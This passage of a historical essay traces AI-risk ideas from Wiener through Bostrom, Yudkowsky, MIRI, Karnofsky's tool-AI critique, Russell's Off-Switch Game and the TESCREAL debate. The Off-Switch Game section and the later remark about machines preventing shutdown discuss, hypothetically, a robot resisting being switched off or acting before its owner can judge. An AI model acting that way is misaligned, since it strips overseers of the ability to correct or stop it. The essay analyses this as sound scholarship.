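Bostrom's university affiliation helped the concern reach a new audience. He could offer academics posts where they could work on human extinction without ending their careers, and he could publish through the usual channels. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, reached the readers of an Oxford University Press book in 2008 because Bostrom and Ćirković edited it. In 2013 Bostrom remarked that a large database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 under "human extinction". The comparison understates the earlier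 work, since a study of nuclear winter or pandemics may never use that phrase, but it made his point about neglect memorable. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about AI to many people outside the transhumanist mailing lists.

The two institutes were allies more than competitors. *Singularity Institute* (2011) names Bostrom among the Californian group's advisers, along with Thiel and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Because of this overlap, Oxford's endorsement was not quite as independent as it might have seemed.

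### Two near cases

The Foresight Institute is fourteen years older than the Singularity Institute. It came first if we count organisations that were concerned about AI among other dangers, but it did not try to work out how to make an AI safe. The Lifeboat Foundation, which Eric Klien started in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, addressed all threats to human survival. It planned "shields" against asteroids, engineered viruses and AI, and settlements in space in case the shields failed. It is known more for its very large advisory boards than for its research. Foresight and Lifeboat both still exist.

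### Karnofsky's criticism

The most thorough outside review came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation. He questioned the institute's staff in February 2011 and asked what a plan for expert panels on misunderstood topics had to do with AI. That summer he corresponded with Tallinn after a phone call that also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. On 11 May 2012 he published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the institute, and advised against donating to it.

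Karnofsky accepted that AI could be a serious danger. He doubted that this institute was reducing it, and gave three main reasons.

Karnofsky thought a Friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if a team finished its theory, the experts approved it, and somebody switched on an all-powerful AI built to follow it. He reasoned that one mistake would be enough and nobody would get a second try, but admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky had also warned that mistakes could not be corrected, but he concluded that a better theory was needed, while Karnofsky concluded that nobody should trust any theory enough to switch on such an AI.

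Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A "tool" AI would do the same for harder questions:

1. It calculates which action would best achieve some result, given the data.
2. It reports that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives.
3. It stops, and a person decides what to do.

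An "agent" AI would carry out the action itself. Wiener had drawn a similar line in 1964 for decisions about nuclear war.

Finally, Karnofsky thought the institute's case required too many things to be true together. AI would have to advance suddenly, one team would have to get far ahead, a theory worked out years earlier would have to fit the machine that team built, and this institute would have to supply the theory. As an illustration, if each condition had an even chance and all were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They are not independent, since a sudden advance would make it easier for one team to pull ahead. But the case for donating to the institute depends on the last condition, which is separate from whether AI is dangerous.

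He criticised the organisation even more harshly, saying that it had few impressive endorsements and few ways to find out whether its ideas were wrong. He added that its members seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational, and that the organisation had failed to prevent a theft.

Yudkowsky answered in June with "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'". He thought it unfair to fault the institute for neglecting tool AI, which was one proposal among many and which hardly anyone had put forward. More importantly, he argued that a tool is safe only if people can judge its advice. A driver knows what a good route looks like, and a bad one delays him by half an hour. But a plan to cure cancer might have a thousand steps that no one fully understood, and the machine would have chosen both the plan and its summary of the plan by a measure of success that its makers could get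 wrong. Wiener had raised the same difficulty about owners who cannot follow their machine's reasoning, and step 3 in Karnofsky's list does not remove it.

The first widely used language models were mostly tools that answered questions and left the rest to the user, so Karnofsky was right that such machines were a practical possibility. But tools did not turn out to be a stable alternative to agents. Developers soon turned them into agents because customers preferred having the work done to reading advice on how to do it.

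Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, replied for the institute in July. He conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism of its management and listed improvements. Within nine months of the criticism, the institute had started a monthly newsletter, held its first workshop on mathematical logic and probability, and sold the Summit to Singularity University, an organisation that taught business people about new technology. Before the review appeared, Muehlhauser had already wanted to move from publicity to research, so Karnofsky probably sped up these changes more than he caused them.

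### What became of them

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It also gave up the Summit, and for some years it concentrated on the mathematics of reliable reasoning. Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute, wrote in 2016 that he had come to take the risk from AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, which he had helped to found, gave MIRI $500,000 that year. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total grants to MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022, more than a hundred times Thiel's first offer.

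The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute had plenty of willing donors, but its standing came from the university, which had the power to close it.

MIRI lost confidence in its own research. In 2018 it began keeping most of its results private because it feared they would help others build dangerous AI. In January 2024 it announced that it was putting policy and public warning first, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better. MIRI now states that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that human extinction is the default outcome, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI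 development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky holds the same position. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, no matter who made it. In his 2000 plan, he was ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China to escape American regulation, and the agreement MIRI wants would also have to cover those countries.

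## How much the AI-risk writers took from Wiener

Many accounts trace today's warnings about AI directly to Wiener. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, calls the people who now give such warnings his successors and says his concerns "have no doubt influenced" them, but it names nobody who took up the subject after reading him. The claim suits both sides of the present dispute, since people who fear AI can cite a distinguished founder and sceptics can argue that his predictions failed.

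Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all warned that a machine might pursue the goal people gave it and sacrifice everything they forgot to mention. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have read this in Wiener, picked it up second-hand or worked it out for themselves.

### What they cited

Four texts did much to carry the concern from Vinge's lecture of 1993 to a book from Oxford University Press in 2008. They cite the earlier writers as follows:

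| Text | Wiener | Good | Turing | Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes, the 1965 paper | No | Names the Three Laws, without a source |
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Not in the reference list | Not in the reference list | Only in a glossary entry on computability | Yes, a robot story of 1947 |
| Bostrom, 2003 | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | No | Yes, the 1965 paper | No | Yes |

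Wiener is missing from all four reference lists, although these writers did cite old and unusual sources. The twenty entries in *Creating Friendly AI* include Machiavelli's *The Prince* and a 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, and six are fiction. Somebody was still revising the list in 2012 but did not add Wiener. In a separate guide to further reading, Yudkowsky listed only two web pages as specifically about Friendly AI: an essay by J. Storrs Hall on ethics for machines and Peter Voss's criticism of it.

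Bostrom gave ten references, four of them to his own work or Yudkowsky's, and the oldest was Drexler's 1986 book. Nine of Vinge's thirty sources were fiction, including Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which is set long after a revolt against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad. Many readers take the name as a nod to Samuel Butler, so Butler's call for war on the machines may have reached Vinge through *Dune*.

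But people can be influenced by a writer they do not cite. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", which is nearly Good's sentence, but he did not credit Good. Vinge remembered a "Meta-Golden Rule" of Good's from the 1960s, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He could not find where Good had said it, so he asked readers for help in his list of sources. Good was also still alive, and Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists him among the people invited to comment in 1998, along with Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and More.

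Nothing in Vinge's essay or Bostrom's paper points so clearly to Wiener. Bostrom did warn that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence because they might get it. Wiener had used "The Monkey's Paw" to make much the same point, but the warning is also a common proverb, so Bostrom need not have taken it from him. Minsky, who worked at MIT as Wiener had, is a more plausible link. He told the same cautionary tales in his afterword to Vinge's novella, though he might have thought of them independently.

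Yudkowsky's history also suggests that he arrived at the problem of goals independently. He came to it when he stopped trusting a superintelligence to find out what was right. In January 2006, after thinking about the subject for more than five years, he wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on it to cite. He probably wouldn't have written that if he had read Wiener's 1960 article.

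### How they found him again

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, looked into the history of the subject in March 2012. He complained that *Creating Friendly AI* cited little of the relevant work, and listed more than thirty books and papers it could have mentioned, including three by Good but none by Wiener.

At the end of that month Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, published his timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. It has no entry for Wiener. Muehlhauser credits a 1947 story by Jack Williamson with showing how hard human values are to state, and Good's lecture with the need to give machines aims that serve people. Wiener's article about purpose, printed in *Science* a year after Good's lecture appeared, would have fitted between that lecture and the novels of the 1960s.

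Muehlhauser came very close to finding it. In a comment under his own timeline, lukeprog quoted a 1974 paper by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi that tries to solve Wiener's "slave paradox" of the intelligent but obedient machine. Versenyi's argument went roughly like this:

1. A machine that reasons for itself will be safe only if it seeks nothing but our goals.
2. To build such a machine, we would need exact knowledge of all our purposes, in every situation that might arise.
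3. A rule such as Asimov's First Law does not remove this need, because a robot cannot avoid harming people unless it knows what is good and bad for them.
4. Only a robot built and programmed just like a human being would know this as well as people do.
5. Such a robot would be far less useful than the machines people wanted.

The third step anticipates Yudkowsky's complaint that moral rules depend on hundreds of human drives the rules leave out. The fourth step is too strong, since a machine might learn what harms people without being built like them, as a vet learns what harms a horse. But Versenyi started from Wiener and reached the central difficulty of Friendly AI 27 years before *Creating Friendly AI*, and the AI-risk writers seem to have taken nothing from him.

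Some readers doubted that the timeline was worthwhile. lukeprog replied that history could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but he had not. Another reader objected that he had picked out the believers and ignored the sceptics. lukeprog asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. Arthur Samuel was one such critic, having denied in 1960 that machines could escape their makers' control. He was answering Wiener, so a history that left out Wiener was likely to miss Samuel too.

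pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, later summarised Muehlhauser's account for the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on giving AI the right goals. Like Muehlhauser, he began with Butler and went on to the science-fiction writers.

In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong read Wiener's 1960 article and was surprised by how closely it matched the site's own themes. He compared passages from it with Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, *Creating Friendly AI*, and the debate over whether people would build tools or agents. The article was probably little known on LessWrong, since the site had been discussing these themes for four years and a well-known source would not have been worth such a post, though one person's surprise does not show what everyone else had read. The same year, *The New York Times* finally printed extracts from Wiener's forgotten essay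 of 1949.

### A sentence for the opening paragraph

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did the most to establish Wiener as a founder of the field. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, so he could reach researchers who did not read LessWrong. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which opens with Wiener's sentence about making sure the purpose put into a machine is the one we really desire. They called the sentence one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful system has an incorrect objective.

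Russell's group proposed that designers stop putting a fixed purpose into the machine. In their model, a person and a robot play a game in which both are scored on how well they achieve what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 plan for an AI that treats its goal as a best guess, but Russell's group set it out as a mathematical problem that other researchers could work on.

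In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) the same group applied the idea to a machine that people might want to stop, and quoted Turing's broadcast remark about turning off the power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 points to its owner or to cost her 8. It has three choices:

| Choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Act at once | ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 |
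| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and let the owner decide | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

The third choice is best because the owner will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner has information it lacks. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 1 point, it would gain nothing by waiting for her.

The table assumes that the owner can judge the action in time, which Wiener doubted. If she catches only one bad action in four, waiting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × ¾ × 8 = 2 points. If she never catches one, waiting is worth 1 point, the same as acting at once, and even a small loss from waiting would make the robot go ahead. The design deals with a wrongly stated purpose but still needs a person who can keep up with the machine.

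Russell quoted Wiener again in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, and compared the problem to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Brian Christian quoted the same sentence in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and Wikipedia's article on AI alignment presents it as a 1960 description of the problem. People often cut the middle of the sentence, where Wiener explains that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. The shortened quotation is still good advice about stating goals, but it omits the condition that made the advice urgent.

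When Russell's group quoted Wiener, the Singularity Institute was already sixteen years old and Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*. Wiener therefore influenced how researchers introduced the problem much more than how the first AI-risk organisations discovered it.

### Weizenbaum and computer ethics

Wiener's readers in the 1970s included Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT computer scientist. In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

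Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living among other people. He did not want a computer to act as a judge or a therapist, however good its results.

Weizenbaum also took up Wiener's argument that people may understand a machine too late to criticise it. Wiener had been thinking of machines that learn and act quickly. Weizenbaum applied the point to the large programs that businesses and armies already used, which could become impossible to understand without learning or acting quickly. A team writes such a program over several years, each member understands one part, and most of them have left by the time it is in use. Nobody can then explain its results,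 but the organisation has come to depend on it.

Weizenbaum's example of lost responsibility was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Officials arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the raids into false ones, which other government leaders then believed. Weizenbaum quoted an admiral who complained that people had become slaves to "these damned computers". The complaint fits Wiener's gadget worshiper, who hands a decision to a machine to avoid the blame.

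John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called his review of Weizenbaum's book "An Unreasonable Book". He objected that Weizenbaum moralised vehemently without saying clearly which research was wrong or why. The criticism is partly justified. If a computer helped patients more than the available doctors could, Weizenbaum would need a stronger reason to withhold it than that it was a computer. His point about programs nobody understands avoids this weakness, because it concerns results that nobody can check.

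Professional codes developed separately. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) dates the first guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, to 1966. American electrical engineers had already adopted principles of conduct in 1912. Müller also reports that in 1968 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a computerised world, and called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists. So Wiener was not the only possible source of this kind of worry either.

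The philosopher Terrell Bynum later argued that Wiener had founded computer ethics in all but name, and Müller follows him in presenting Wiener as having warned of AI before the term existed. Bynum wrote this after the field had its own textbooks. Computer ethicists therefore also adopted Wiener partly in retrospect, although they have a direct connection to him through Weizenbaum that the AI-risk writers lack.

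### What each side left out

Müller illustrates Wiener's warnings with his remark that people might use machines to increase their control over everyone else. Müller does not mention the learning machine that Wiener compared to a genie in the same chapter, and he lists existential risk from AI among the issues that did not exist before digital technology. Computer ethicists remembered Wiener for his distrust of the machines' owners, while Russell and his colleagues remembered his warning about badly stated goals.

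| Wiener's concern | AI-risk writers up to 2008 | Weizenbaum and computer ethics |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose stated wrongly | Central | Minor |
| Understanding that comes too late | Mainly for superintelligent machines | For large programs already in use |
| Lost jobs | Minor | Important |
| The power of owners | Mainly a question of whose values the AI gets | Central |
| A scientist's duty to refuse some work | Mostly rejected | Central for Weizenbaum |

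The AI-risk writers did write a little about jobs and power. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, but he treated the resulting unemployment as a symptom of the approaching Singularity and proposed nothing for the unemployed. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might serve only the people who built or commissioned it. He wanted everyone to get a share of the benefits, and thought even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. His argument makes inequality seem unimportant only if the machine works and its owners share the benefits.

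The AI-risk writers differed from Wiener most sharply over whether to refuse to work on dangerous technology. Wiener had refused to help a missile maker. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and giving up the technology. He argued that a law could not guarantee a Friendly AI, just as it could not make bad programmers write well-organised code, because they would write something that looked right to an inspector. He also argued that if America banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until a hostile government, and finally a lone hacker, could build an AI. He therefore recommended "selective support", or backing the technology one wants to arrive first.

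Selective support begins to work with the first supporter, while a ban does nothing until it has enough political power behind it. But under selective support, supporters have to help build the dangerous machine. Wiener refused, even though he too doubted that refusal would stop anything.

### The argument over TESCREAL

In the 2020s some critics in AI ethics criticised the AI-risk writers' intellectual ancestry. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (here, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's money or career) and longtermism (the view that the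 far future should weigh heavily in our decisions).

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of a superhuman future, and that this vision grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They think the vision explains both why companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do almost anything, and why the same circles fear it. In their view, talk of saving humanity from a future AI also distracts from the people existing systems harm and from the companies that gain power.

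There is good evidence that the movements overlap. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute's first donor, for example, all belonged to the Extropians' mailing list. The evidence that the movements descend from eugenics is more mixed. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make this irrelevant. In a 1996 message to the Extropians, he made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur, for which he apologised in 2023.

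Huxley's word "transhumanism" should be judged by the same test as Wiener's sentence. The Extropians shared the word and a hope of improving human abilities with Huxley, but this does not show that they got their ideas from him. Most of them distrusted government and wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, while the eugenicists wanted the state or society to decide who should have children. Gebru and Torres reply that a voluntary programme can still rank some kinds of people above others. This criticism concerns what transhumanists believe and would hold whether or not they had read Huxley.

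Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, had already attacked the idea in 2023, when Torres was promoting it in articles. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that socialists had held many of the same hopes for technology. Ozy Brennan, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the acronym combines groups that disagree with one another. They do disagree about the most important practical question, which is whether to build AGI quickly or stop it. Gebru and Torres see these positions as two branches of one belief, that AGI will decide humanity's future. That is accurate as far as it goes, but the two policies have little else in common.

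The political theorist Apolline Taillandier tells a less unified story. In "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat" (2021), she follows transhumanists from the Extropians' promise of unlimited growth to the later concern with catastrophes that could cut it short. This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Bostrom could fear superintelligence and still want it. The science writer Adam Becker's more hostile account, *More Everything Forever* (2025), likewise treats Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about AI as parts of the same faith in technology.

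An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. A machine that cannot finish its task once switched off has a reason to prevent that, whoever first noticed it. Wiener was not a transhumanist, did not want machines to replace people, and feared the power of corporations and governments as much as Gebru and Torres do. He still concluded that a machine might ruin its owners by doing what they had asked, so that argument cannot depend on transhumanist values.

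Other parts of the AI-risk case do depend on such values. Wiener's reasoning gives no reason to build a superintelligence. Bostrom's reasons were the benefits he expected, which included indefinite life, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen bodies, and the protection it might offer against nanotechnology. Someone who does not want these benefits, or doubts that nanotechnology will soon wipe out humanity, has much less reason to take the risk.

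Gebru and Torres's main safety argument also doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers test a bridge or a drug against a statement of what it is supposed to do, and that nobody can write such a statement for a machine meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks. Such a system can still cause trouble, as Wiener's bottle factory did, but its makers at least know what to test. Gebru and Torres agree with MIRI that work on AGI should stop, though they place MIRI's founders in the TESCREAL bundle.
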